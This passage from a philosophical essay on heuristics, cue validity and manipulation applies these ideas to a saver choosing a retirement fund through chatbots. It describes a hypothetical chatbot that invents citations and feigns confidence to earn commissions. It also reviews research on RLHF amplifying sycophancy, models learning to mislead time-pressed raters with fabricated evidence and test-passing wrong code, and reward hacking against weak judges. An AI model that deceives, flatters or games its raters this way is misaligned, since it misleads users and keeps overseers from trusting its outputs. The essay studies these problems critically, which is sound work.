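| She recognises both | 1,225 | 0.6 | 735 |
| Total | 4,950 | | 3,347.5 |

That is 67.6%, nearly eight points more than her better-informed sister scores. The formula puts the peak at 60 cities, with 68.1%. Goldstein and Gigerenzer prove that knowing less can beat knowing more whenever α is greater than β, provided that both stay fixed as n changes. In real life they don't, because each newly recognised city changes the pairs from which they are calculated. So the researchers also had a program learn to recognise 83 German cities in the order in which Chicago students were likely to have heard of them. Even when the program knew two good cues about every city, it gave fewer right answers when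 it recognised all 83 than when it recognised 23.

People seem to use the rule. When 22 Chicago students judged pairs of German cities, an average of 90% of their choices fitted the heuristic in the cases where it applied. Todd and Gigerenzer report a test closer to the saver's problem, in which researchers asked people which companies they recognised and built share portfolios from the best-known ones. The portfolios matched and often beat those of professional stock pickers. But the trial was short, and Todd and Gigerenzer say it doesn't show that investors choose this way.

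The city tests don't reveal a weakness in the recognition rule: people often can't tell why they recognise something. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed people a list of unknown names, and a day later some of those names struck them as famous because they had seen them on the list.

### Where simple rules do well

The results point to three conditions that favour simple rules: uncertainty, a shortage of past cases to learn from, and overlap among the cues. Hertwig and colleagues report that, other things being equal, the harder an outcome is to predict, the more likely a simple heuristic is to match or beat a complex method. A shortage of cases matters because variance then causes the most error, and overlap matters because a cue that repeats the others adds little. Early work on tallying found that it did well when a linear formula could explain no more than roughly half the variation in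 the outcome, when there were roughly ten or fewer cases for each cue, and when the cues were correlated.

The relative weight of the cues also matters. Suppose four cues deserve the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can never outweigh the first. A person who checks the cues in order and stops at the first one that distinguishes between the options will therefore make the same choice as someone who adds up all four. Psychologists call such weights non-compensatory. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) describe this as one of three conditions under which a one-cue-at-a-time rule has no more bias than a weighted sum. They cite a study by Özgür Şimşek that found these conditions very common in 51 real data sets. In the median data set, such a rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos are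 sympathetic to Gigerenzer's programme, and one of them works at the institute where it began.

Take-the-best has a smaller advantage over more powerful methods. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and other powerful methods on the city-size problem. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the methods had seen up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they had seen more. Henry Brighton later found that the comparison had tested the methods partly on cities they had already seen, and that take-the-best led throughout under a stricter test. Gigerenzer has recently made a more modest claim, that his group has found some data sets on which heuristics do as well as modern machine-learning methods or better.

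Choosing a fund seems to fit the conditions fairly well. The future is uncertain, any one saver has seen few funds, and her three cues overlap, since the chatbot's tone, citations and remark about popularity all come from the same source. Under these conditions a person loses little by ignoring some of her cues, but the cues she keeps may still be worthless. All four methods in the 1999 contest used the same cues, and if those cues had been worthless, neither regression nor take-the-best would have done better than chance. Someone who defends the saver by pointing out that markets are unpredictable still has to show that a chatbot's confidence is a sign of a good fund.

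### The dispute over whether this is rationality

Most psychologists who wrote about heuristics in the 1970s and 1980s were studying mistakes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky led this work, which became known as the heuristics-and-biases programme. In their most famous problem, people read a description of a woman named Linda that makes her sound like a feminist. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

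Gigerenzer replies that "probable" is ambiguous when it applies to one person, and may mean no more than "plausible". The error largely disappears when the question is how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. More broadly, he complains that the programme judged people by rules that hold only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where one knows every possible outcome in advance, as in roulette. Most important decisions are not like that. Gigerenzer quotes John Maynard Keynes, whose examples of real uncertainty included the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years. A saver choosing a retirement fund has to guess at much the same things.

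Kahneman thought that defenders of human rationality had too many excuses, and joked that one of temporary insanity, a difficult childhood, entrapment or judicial mistake would always work. People who get one of the classic reasoning problems wrong tend to get others wrong too. This is evidence against the most convenient excuse, that the mistakes are momentary slips, because slips would be random. The pattern doesn't show that every norm used to judge the answers is correct, since people can also share a sensible reading of a question that the experimenter didn't intend. But it does suggest that some of the errors are real.

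Some philosophers have treated the dispute as a matter of degree, with one side calling the glass half empty and the other half full. Gigerenzer, who describes himself as a contestant in the dispute, says these philosophers missed the point because the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning. He also says that he and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on violations of the classical rules and found no evidence that the violations lost people money, harmed their health or shortened their lives. This finding gives his position less support if few of the studies set out to measure such harms.

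The saver's case suggests that each side is right about part of her decision. How much a 1% annual charge will take from her savings over twenty years, at an assumed rate of growth, is a small-world question with one correct answer, and a rule of thumb that gives a different answer is wrong. Nobody can calculate today which fund will do best, so a simple rule with a good record may be the best available way to choose one.

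### Whose rationality it is

Another criticism is that people may not deserve the credit when their heuristics work. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, point out that some cicadas emerge every 17 years, a prime number, which makes it hard for predators with shorter cycles to keep in step with them. Nobody concludes that cicadas understand prime numbers. Similarly, a baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that his angle of gaze to it stays constant, and most fielders don't know that they do this. Boudry and colleagues argue that in such cases evolution found a good method and the person merely carries it out. He is neither rational nor irrational, because he isn't reasoning. They call the mistake of crediting him a "locus shift".

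Boudry and colleagues think that to earn credit for being rational, a person needs some grasp of why the method works. They call this cognitive transparency. They note that Gigerenzer's own group could hardly believe the first results for take-the-best, so ordinary users can't have known why it succeeds. But they don't require a grasp of the statistics. They accept that some people who rely on recognition are being rational, because these people can explain that larger cities are in the news more and will drop the rule when they have good reason to think it fails.

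This gives a defender of the bypassing test another reason to reject the objection's third step. If "rational" only means that the method tends to succeed, an influence that works through an unexamined habit could bypass reason even when the habit is reliable. A familiar problem with this view is that it implies the woman who recognises her brother's voice on the phone isn't using her reason either.

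I think the concession about people who drop a rule when it fails offers a better standard. It requires more than a good record but less than an explanation. The saver would pass if learning about a commission made her stop treating the chatbot's confidence as a sign of research, and fail otherwise.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check that a shortcut is reliable where they use it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011), in *The recognition heuristic*, review a decade of experiments and find that people follow recognition more where it is more valid, but that many stick to it even when other cues contradict it. Todd and Gigerenzer report that over 90% of participants kept to the rule after learning facts that should have led them to abandon it. These participants may have been stubborn, or they may have reasonably judged that recognition was still the better guide.

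### Reliable for what, and compared with what

This research supports the objection's second step only for cues that have a good record in the setting where people use them. The tests also favoured heuristics in one respect, because nobody was manipulating the cues, such as a German city's football team, to mislead people about the city's population.

To find out whether the saver's reliance on confidence was reasonable, someone would have to choose a set of questions like hers, decide what makes an answer right, and count how often the chatbot's confident answers were right. "Right" could mean the higher return after five years, the lower charges, or the better match to how much risk she can afford, and confidence could predict one of these well and another badly. Good results on geography questions would not help, nor would good results from last year's version of the chatbot without a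 fresh check.

A cue's measured validity would still need to be compared with the alternatives. A cue with a validity of 0.6 may be reasonable to follow if the alternative is a coin toss and little money is at stake, but not if spending ten minutes checking a table of charges would do better.

Even a good count would not settle whether the saver was manipulated. If most of the funds that earn the company a commission happen to be good, the commission chatbot's confidence could also have a validity of 0.8, although the chatbot would be no less confident about a bad fund.

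## Telling a reliable shortcut from an exploited one

A good record does not show that the commission chatbot isn't manipulative, because it would have the same record if its company happened to sell good funds. The main reply to the objection is therefore based on what the influencer has done to the cue. People may rely on shortcuts, and others may appeal to them, but an influencer manipulates when he uses a cue that he has made uninformative. For example, a citation normally indicates that somebody has looked something up. A company that attaches citations to every answer, whether or not anybody has done so, makes them uninformative but still profits from readers' trust in them. The reply accepts that influencing people through cues does not in itself bypass their reason, and it offers the further criterion needed to answer the objection.

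### Benign and hostile environments

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes between benign and hostile environments for fast thinking in *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, a 2021 Quillette review of a book by Steven Pinker. An environment is benign if it contains useful cues and nobody adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on them. It is hostile if useful cues are scarce or misleading, or if others work out which cues people use and arrange them for their own benefit. Stanovich's main example of this is the advertising industry, and a smaller one is a shop selling an extended warranty on a $150 gadget.

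An environment can be hostile to a shortcut without an influencer having arranged it. A mushroom picker who moves abroad and still judges mushrooms by the colours she learned at home may be fatally poisoned, but nobody has manipulated her.

Stanovich advises overriding fast thinking with slow thinking in hostile environments. That works for the warranty, because a buyer can compare its price with the cost of a new gadget and the chance of a breakdown. It helps the saver less, because she could think about the chatbot's tone at length without learning whether it varies with the evidence. She needs different information, such as a table of charges or a statement of who pays the company.

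### Catching a ball and catching a liar

The philosopher Kim Sterelny used a similar contrast in 2003 to argue that simple rules fail against intelligent opponents. He wrote, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." A ball's flight does not depend on how the fielder tracks it, but a liar who learns that people trust steady eye contact can practise it. Sterelny complained that tests of heuristics rarely included anyone who competed with the user or responded to what the user did. He asked for experiments or models on harder judgements, such as whether someone is lying or would make a reliable partner.

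In 2020 Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, took up the challenge with a computer tournament. The contestants played one-shot games, in which two players choose at the same time, once, and a table fixes what each of them earns. In this small invented example, one player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's earnings come first:

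| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 50, 40 | 20, 80 | 90, 30 |
| Down | 60, 70 | 40, 20 | 10, 50 |

A player using a shortcut called Level-1 ignores the other player's earnings, assumes he chooses at random, and picks the action with the highest average payoff. For the row player, Up averages 53.3 and Down 36.7, so she plays Up. Game theory's standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In this game, it is Down and Left.

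The example also shows how someone can exploit a shortcut. A column player who expects Level-1 will choose Centre, which earns him 80 and leaves his opponent with 20. Another contestant, Level-2, does this by assuming that the opponent uses Level-1 and picking the best reply.

The ten strategies were the Nash equilibrium, random choice and eight heuristics. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig varied the number of actions from 2 to 20, the share of earnings hidden from the players from 0 to 80% in steps of five, and whether the players' interests tended to be opposed, unrelated or aligned. That makes 19 × 17 × 3 = 969 environments. In each one the computer drew 25,000 random games and matched every strategy with every other and with itself. These are the average earnings of four contestants, on a scale where a typical cell of the table is worth zero:

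| Strategy | Typical opponent, all environments | Typical opponent, opposed interests | Worst opponent, opposed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 27.4 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| MaxMin (pick the action whose worst result is least bad) | 17.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Nash equilibrium | 21.2 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Random choice | 1.3 | −4.3 | −15.3 |

Hertwig and colleagues present the results as contradicting Sterelny, since Level-1 beat the Nash equilibrium even where interests were opposed. Level-1 won partly because of how the researchers programmed the equilibrium strategy, which chose at random when a game had no equilibrium of the simple kind they used. This happened in 93% of the largest games with opposed interests. In games that did have such an equilibrium, the strategy was among the leaders in average earnings but never led alone.

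The last column supports Sterelny more than the summary does. When interests were opposed and each strategy faced the opponent against which it did worst, Level-1 did worse than random choice. Yet MaxMin, which is just as simple, was the only one of the ten strategies to stay above zero. A simple rule can therefore work against a hostile opponent if it doesn't depend on guessing what he will do. The saver could likewise refuse any fund whose charges exceed a fixed limit, whatever the chatbot says about it. She would miss some good funds, just as MaxMin earned less than Level-1 against typical opponents.

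However, the tournament leaves out deception. The players send no messages and never meet again, so nobody can bluff, fake a cue or gain a reputation for lying. The computer also hides earnings at random, and the players assume that the hidden numbers resemble the visible ones. A manipulator would exploit that assumption by choosing which numbers to hide. The results are therefore good evidence about competition between rivals, but not about deception, which Sterelny also asked about.

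### How an influencer ruins a cue

A made-up example shows how faking a cue affects someone who relies on it. Suppose a listener hears 200 claims, half of them true. Speakers cite a source for 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. She believes the claims that come with a citation and rejects the rest. Of the 110 claims with citations, 80 are true, so the cue's validity is 80/110, or 0.73. She is right about those 80 and about the 70 false claims without citations, which is 150 of the 200 claims, or 75%.

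Then an influencer takes over and cites a source for 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones:

| | True claims with a citation | False claims with a citation | Cue validity | Listener is right about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80/110 = 0.73 | 80 + 70 = 150 (75%) |
| After | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 95/185 = 0.51 | 95 + 10 = 105 (52.5%) |

She now does little better than someone tossing a coin, and she holds 90 false beliefs instead of 30. But she feels as sure as before, because she is still going by the old record, in which nearly three out of four cited claims were true. The rise in cited claims from 110 to 185 might warn her, just as a shopper who sees "special offer" on every shelf has reason to distrust the label even without checking prices. But few people keep count of how often a chatbot cites something.

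Validity also depends on how many claims are true to begin with. If a share b of all claims is true, and the cue accompanies a share t of the true ones and a share f of the false ones, then

validity = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

If the original speakers behave as before but only one claim in five is true, validity falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4, although nobody has exploited the shortcut. If the influencer keeps citing sources for nearly everything while nine claims in ten happen to be true, validity is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.09) = 0.90. The same is true of the commission chatbot when most of its company's funds are good.

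The ratio of t to f better shows what the influencer has done. It was 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, before he arrived and 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, afterwards. If the ratio is exactly 1, the listener learns nothing from the cue that she could not have guessed from the share of claims that are true.

### Would the cue have been there anyway?

f is the rate at which an influencer uses the cue when the claim is false. For a single conversation, the equivalent question is whether the influencer would have used the cue if the claim had been false or the option worse. Advice requires the second condition because one fund can be worse than another even if every statement in its favour is true.

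In the saver's case, the question applies to each cue separately. For confidence and citations, the answers follow from how the two chatbots were set up. If the fund had been worse, the honest chatbot would have replied differently, but the commission chatbot would not have.

The remark that most savers choose this fund is harder to judge, even when it is true. They may have chosen it because it is good, or because their bank listed it first. In the second case, the honest chatbot could say the same of a mediocre fund, so it would do better to leave the remark out or explain how little it shows.

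Fluency raises the same difficulty here as it did for Gorin's definition, because the honest chatbot writes just as well about a bad fund. A sensible restriction is to ask whether anything the saver relies on would have looked different if the fund had been bad. The honest chatbot would have expressed its doubts fluently, and she would presumably have held back. The commission chatbot's answer would have given her no reason to hesitate.

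### Hard cases

Suppose a chatbot has excellent grounds for recommending a fund, but invents two sources to make the recommendation more convincing. It would not have recommended a worse fund, so the question as it stands wrongly implies that the invented sources are acceptable. A citation supports a recommendation only by indicating that a real source backs it. So the question must also cover whatever the cue directly indicates. Here, that means asking whether the citations would have been there if the sources did not exist, and they would, because the chatbot invented them.

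A true conclusion does not excuse the method either. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, argues that even if she had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it. The saver could make the same complaint about the commission chatbot even if her fund did well.

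In the reverse case, someone selfish uses a valid cue. A fund company advertises its low charges because it wants a saver's money, and it would not have mentioned high ones. The saver can rely on the advertisement however greedy the company is. But suppose the company mentions charges when they are low, last year's return when that was high, and the fund's popularity when it has nothing better. Each cue is accurate, and the company would not have used it if it were false. Yet the saver would have seen something persuasive whatever the fund was like, so here too one has to consider together all the cues she relies on.

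A shortcut's reliability depends on the whole environment, but whether a speaker is exploiting it depends on how that speaker uses the cue. Suppose one speaker in ten cites sources at the original honest rates and the other nine cite them for nearly everything. If a listener can't tell the speakers apart, the validity of citations as a cue is about 0.53. When she trusts the honest speaker's citations, she is relying on a poor cue, but he hasn't manipulated her. If only one speaker in ten is dishonest, the validity is about 0.69. Her reliance is then fairly reasonable, and the dishonest speaker is exploiting trust that the others earned.

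### Leaving out true things

An influencer can also mislead by omission while every statement he makes is true and he believes his own conclusion. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls one version of this "rational manipulation". Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows of some facts about fetal development that would make him wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey sets five conditions:

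1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of something.
2. She holds it to be true and rationally justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that Bob might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

Anna would not have argued for her position if she had thought it false, so her arguments do depend on what she believes. But Bob also relies on a less obvious cue. Because she seems to be giving him the full picture, he infers that she knows of nothing else he would want to consider. She would have given that impression either way, so the cue is uninformative.

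Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob by disrespecting his consent and his autonomy, both as a thinker and as someone who runs his own life. The argument from consent is the easiest to apply to other cases. Persuaders are more convincing when they seem frank and fully informed, and Anna's tactic fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test" because it works only if Bob doesn't know about it.

The fifth condition excuses much one-sided argument. Jurors know that rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers expect a salesperson to praise the goods. Breakey also excuses people who lack the time to cover everything, and people who merely put their best points first. He makes no such allowance where expectations are unclear. A persuader who thinks it obvious that she is acting as an advocate may still be manipulating someone who has reason to think otherwise.

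A chatbot that recommends funds is often in that unclear position. On a page headed "Our funds", the saver should expect a sales pitch. If a general-purpose assistant leaves out last year's losses because it predicts she would panic, she has much less warning that the information is selective, even if the prediction is right. Saving her from a mistake may sometimes justify the omission, but she still didn't know that the assistant was choosing her evidence.

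### Caring about the target's reasons

Nagging doesn't fit the question. A father who asks his son every day whether he has booked a dental check-up would stop if check-ups were useless, so his nagging depends on the facts. But the son gives in to pressure, like the parent who bought the phone. Klenk repeats a nastier example of Gorin's, in which a man competing for a promotion openly drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk until she relapses. He isn't using a cue to convince her of anything, and he makes no secret of what he wants.

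Klenk's account of manipulation as carelessness covers both cases, because it depends on whether the influencer cared about showing the target her reasons. Klenk says the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed them. He compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls "bullshit", which differs from lying in that the speaker doesn't care whether what he says is true.

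He illustrates the account with an app that sends reminders to meditate. If the designers would have sent the reminders whether or not they showed users a reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's own wording of this example gives the yes and the no the wrong way round.)

The counterfactual question about cues and Klenk's account can give different verdicts:

| Case | Question about the cue | Klenk's account |
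|---|---|---|
| Invented sources for a good fund | Manipulation, since no real source was needed | Manipulation |
| A greedy company advertises its low charges | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if it chose the advertisement only because it sells |
| An honest speaker among dishonest ones | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Anna leaves out facts that might mislead Bob | Manipulation, since she would have seemed frank anyway | Probably not, since she chooses her arguments to show him reasons |
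| A father nags about the dentist | Does not apply | Manipulation, though perhaps harmless |
| A sincere crank cites bad studies | Manipulation, as the question is worded | Not manipulation |

The crank's case shows a fault in the question's wording. His claim is false and he used the cue anyway, so the answer is yes, even though he is only mistaken. The same applies to a doctor who confidently prescribed a treatment that later trials showed to be useless. A better question is whether the influencer would have used the cue if the evidence available to him had pointed the other way. Available evidence has to include what he could have gathered, because a company could otherwise protect itself by never testing its funds.

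Asking about the cue is more useful for judging the greedy company. Klenk's account counts a great many ordinary sales as manipulation. He can accept that because he doesn't mean the word as a criticism, but readers of a study will take it as one. His account is still the better guide to nagging and temptation, where the target may not come to believe anything false. The practical course for someone judging a conversation is to ask about the cues first and then, whatever the answer, ask whether the influencer was trying to show the target reasons or only to get a result.

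People can still disagree about how uninformative a cue must be before using it counts as exploitation. In the worked example, the ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.06. If an adviser cites sources for 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones, the ratio is 1.6, and the ratio alone doesn't determine whether he is manipulative or merely sloppy. People can also disagree about how much worse the option has to be in the counterfactual question. Many salespeople would recommend a mediocre fund but not a fraudulent one, so the answer depends on which alternative one has in mind.

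People also disagree about whether manipulation needs a manipulator. Klenk argues in his 2022 chapter that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it "in the relevant sense". The injustice is often another person's carelessness, but need not be. Klenk points out that Othello would have the same complaint about how he came by his belief if Iago had been a machine. But if a man walks home because a thief took his wallet, an injustice also explains his behaviour, and nobody would say that his walk was manipulated. So the account depends heavily on which explanations count as relevant. The dispute matters for chatbots because training can teach a model to use a cue whether or not it is informative, without anyone intending it.

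## How training on human feedback exploits raters' shortcuts

A chatbot can behave like the commission chatbot even if its developer has nothing to sell. One cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a popular way of training language models on people's ratings. It has three steps:

1. People rate the model's answers, or say which of two answers is better.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, so that it can score any new answer.
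3. They adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

Developers want correct and useful answers, but raters can only say which answers look correct and useful to them, and the reward model only imitates the raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that experts without a time limit would come closer to the truth, but they cost too much to rate as many answers as training needs.

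### What raters go by

Raters are usually in a hurry. Wen and colleagues gave theirs three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. So raters rely on cues, and earlier studies found that they approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or in agreement with the user. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a fluent explanation may also make people accept a recommendation without showing them what it was really based on.

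The best measurements of how length and citations relate to raters' votes come from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to a public website asked a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots that could search the web, and voted for the better one. From 12,652 votes collected over seven weeks, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, where zero means no association. The coefficient was 0.334 for length, or 0.156 when the question asked for a simple fact, and 0.209 for the number of citations.

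The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Citations irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may also have been better in ways that nobody measured.

Other raters use citations more carefully. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people who judged answers to research questions preferred more varied sources but fewer citations. They also marked an answer down when the citations in the text didn't match its reference list. The same analysis found the preference for fewer, more varied citations in votes that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues collected for *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compared answers based on scientific papers. The difference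 may be because researchers know what a good citation looks like, but the questions were also of a different kind.

### How optimisation spreads a cue

Raters' shortcuts would do limited harm if they only added some noise to the ratings. The trouble comes in the third step, when developers optimise the model against a reward that includes the shortcuts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In an idealised version of the training, each possible answer's new probability is

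new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developers push for reward.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point higher than every correcting one. The share of agreeing answers rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2 and 83% at β = 3. If correcting answers score one point higher instead, the share falls to 8%, 3% and 1%. A model that starts out agreeing with the false belief in only one of a thousand answers would do so 2% of the time at β = 3, so a model that knows its subject well is much less affected.

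The same formula applies to any cue that earns reward. If the reward model scores a citation highly whether or not the source supports the claim, training will spread citations to wrong answers as well as right ones, because a model that can't find the right answer can still produce a citation. Citations then become a less valid cue, as they did for the listener who trusted cited claims, even though no rater or developer intended this.

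Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward back to the raters. But a reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the common way of fitting the model averages the logarithms of the odds. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 95% prefer the correction because it is plainly better. The average log-odds is then about −0.11, and the reward model favours correction. A few comparisons in which raters can see the mistake clearly may therefore outweigh many in which they lean slightly towards flattery.

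Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst where the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as happens on sites like Search Arena. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

Researchers tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added hints such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. The more answers they drew, the more often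 the chosen answer agreed with the user on those questions, and the less often it did on the others. So training on human feedback can make chatbots more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others, and most of the questions in this test were of the second kind.

### An early demonstration and the dispute over it

These results concern scores from reward models, but Wen and colleagues asked whether training also makes a model better at fooling people. They used two tasks whose answers they could check independently. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The raters were 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 computer science and engineering students for the second. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Raters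 judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed how often the raters thought so:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings collected for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
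| Reading, votes from a general chatbot site | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters put in at least as much effort with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for reading in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, the wrong answers had more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

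Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the reading experiment's code and found serious problems. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The language model saw a shortened passage that lacked the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In those cases, training could improve only how convincing its answers sounded. When the researchers used a newer language model, gave the full passages to both it and the reward model, and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

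This weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the critics tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human raters. Their own check also complicates their diagnosis. They count a model as exploiting its reward if accuracy falls as the reward rises. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Perhaps the original result depended on the older model too. But their criterion is stricter than the finding in dispute, since correctness hardly changed in the original study. It would miss a model that kept guessing while becoming more convincing.

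*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the LessWrong forum, was published with a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage on purpose because real raters cannot check long articles either. That is true of many raters, but the raters in this study had the passage for three minutes, and the reward model never had it. I think the reading experiment is best treated as evidence about an extreme case, in which training can rely only on the raters' cues. The critique weakens the programming result less. Some problems and programs were cut short there too, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

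The critics don't dispute the general risk, and say companies have already seen it in deployed systems trained on user feedback. Shapira and colleagues likewise cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI blamed a lapse in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term signals of what users liked.

### A better-controlled test, and a partial remedy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, avoid the problem of the missing passage by using mathematics questions, which the judge could read in full. The judge was a language model weaker than the one being trained, so the study is evidence about limited judges in general but not about people. With this judge alone, reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct, so its approval, treated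 as a cue, lost validity in the same way.

They then added a critic. After the model proposed a solution, a second copy of it argued that the solution was wrong, and the judge voted eight times after reading both. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic got the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without the critic. Training the model on the correct answers gave 77.3%. More importantly, accuracy no longer dropped as training went on, so developers who have no answer key don't have to guess when to stop.

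But the critics also found a shortcut in early trials. Their critiques grew longer and longer, and they won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which they admit also prevents a critic from explaining a difficult mistake properly.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct remedy for sycophancy: subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible. They haven't trained a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement and knowledge of which of the user's beliefs are false. Identifying false beliefs is feasible for trivia questions but hard for the saver's opinion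 about next year's markets.

### Whether exploitation needs an intention

The trained model in the programming experiment exploited raters' habit of trying a few easy tests. Wen and colleagues call this "unintended", meaning that the developers did not set out to produce it. The term leaves open whether the model intended anything, and whether that matters.

The definitions of Hanna, Gorin and Renzo all include intention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Whitfield's as requiring an "intentional attempt by an agent". In the programming case, neither the raters nor the developers had such an intention, so only the model could have had it. The best evidence that it did is that its wrong programs passed tests that raters wrote later and that played no part in training. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, and the raters'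 tests were easy as well.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity to spot flawed programs. It had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. The detector may have failed because this model wasn't scheming, though there are many other possible reasons.

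On these accounts, if nobody intended the effect, the result is a misleading product and the complaint against the developer is carelessness. The verdict on the same model can also change with the developer's reason for releasing it. Suppose a developer learns that its reward model favours agreement on a third of such questions, and releases the chatbot because agreeable chatbots keep their customers. The developer now intends to profit from people's liking for agreement, so the same words become a means of manipulation. If the developer releases it only because a fix would be expensive, it foresees the effect without aiming at it, and a strict account of intention would not count this as manipulation.

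Other accounts of manipulation require less. Raz's and Barnhill's don't mention intention, though both writers were presumably thinking of human manipulators. Klenk's careless manipulator still aims at some effect. If we drop that aim, we are left with a process that is insensitive to the target's reasons. People can test whether a trained model fits this description without settling whether it has a mind.

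Sycophancy is the easiest case to test. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can favour agreement with both sides of the same question. For example, two savers with the same finances might tell a chatbot that they prefer different funds. If the chatbot congratulates both, neither has learned anything about her fund, and on the insensitivity view it has manipulated them both.

This view covers too much. A stopped clock is also insensitive to anyone's reasons, and it misleads people without manipulating them. Requiring that the cue be there because it moved people would exclude the clock, which shows ten to four because its battery ran out. It would still include the chatbot, which agrees because agreeable answers earned higher ratings. It would also include some cases in nature, such as an orchid that attracts male wasps by resembling a female, but I think most people would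 accept that the orchid manipulates wasps in a loose sense. The requirement is hard to apply in practice, because showing why a chatbot uses a cue takes evidence about its training, which outsiders seldom have. The two savers can show only that the chatbot's agreement doesn't depend on the fund.

Mirsky and colleagues distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception, and the distinction affects the remedy. A model that plans to deceive may behave well while someone is checking. A habit left over from training involves no such plan, so better rewards may remove it, although further training can replace it with another habit, as it did with the long-winded critics.

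## Judging when trust in someone's word is reasonable

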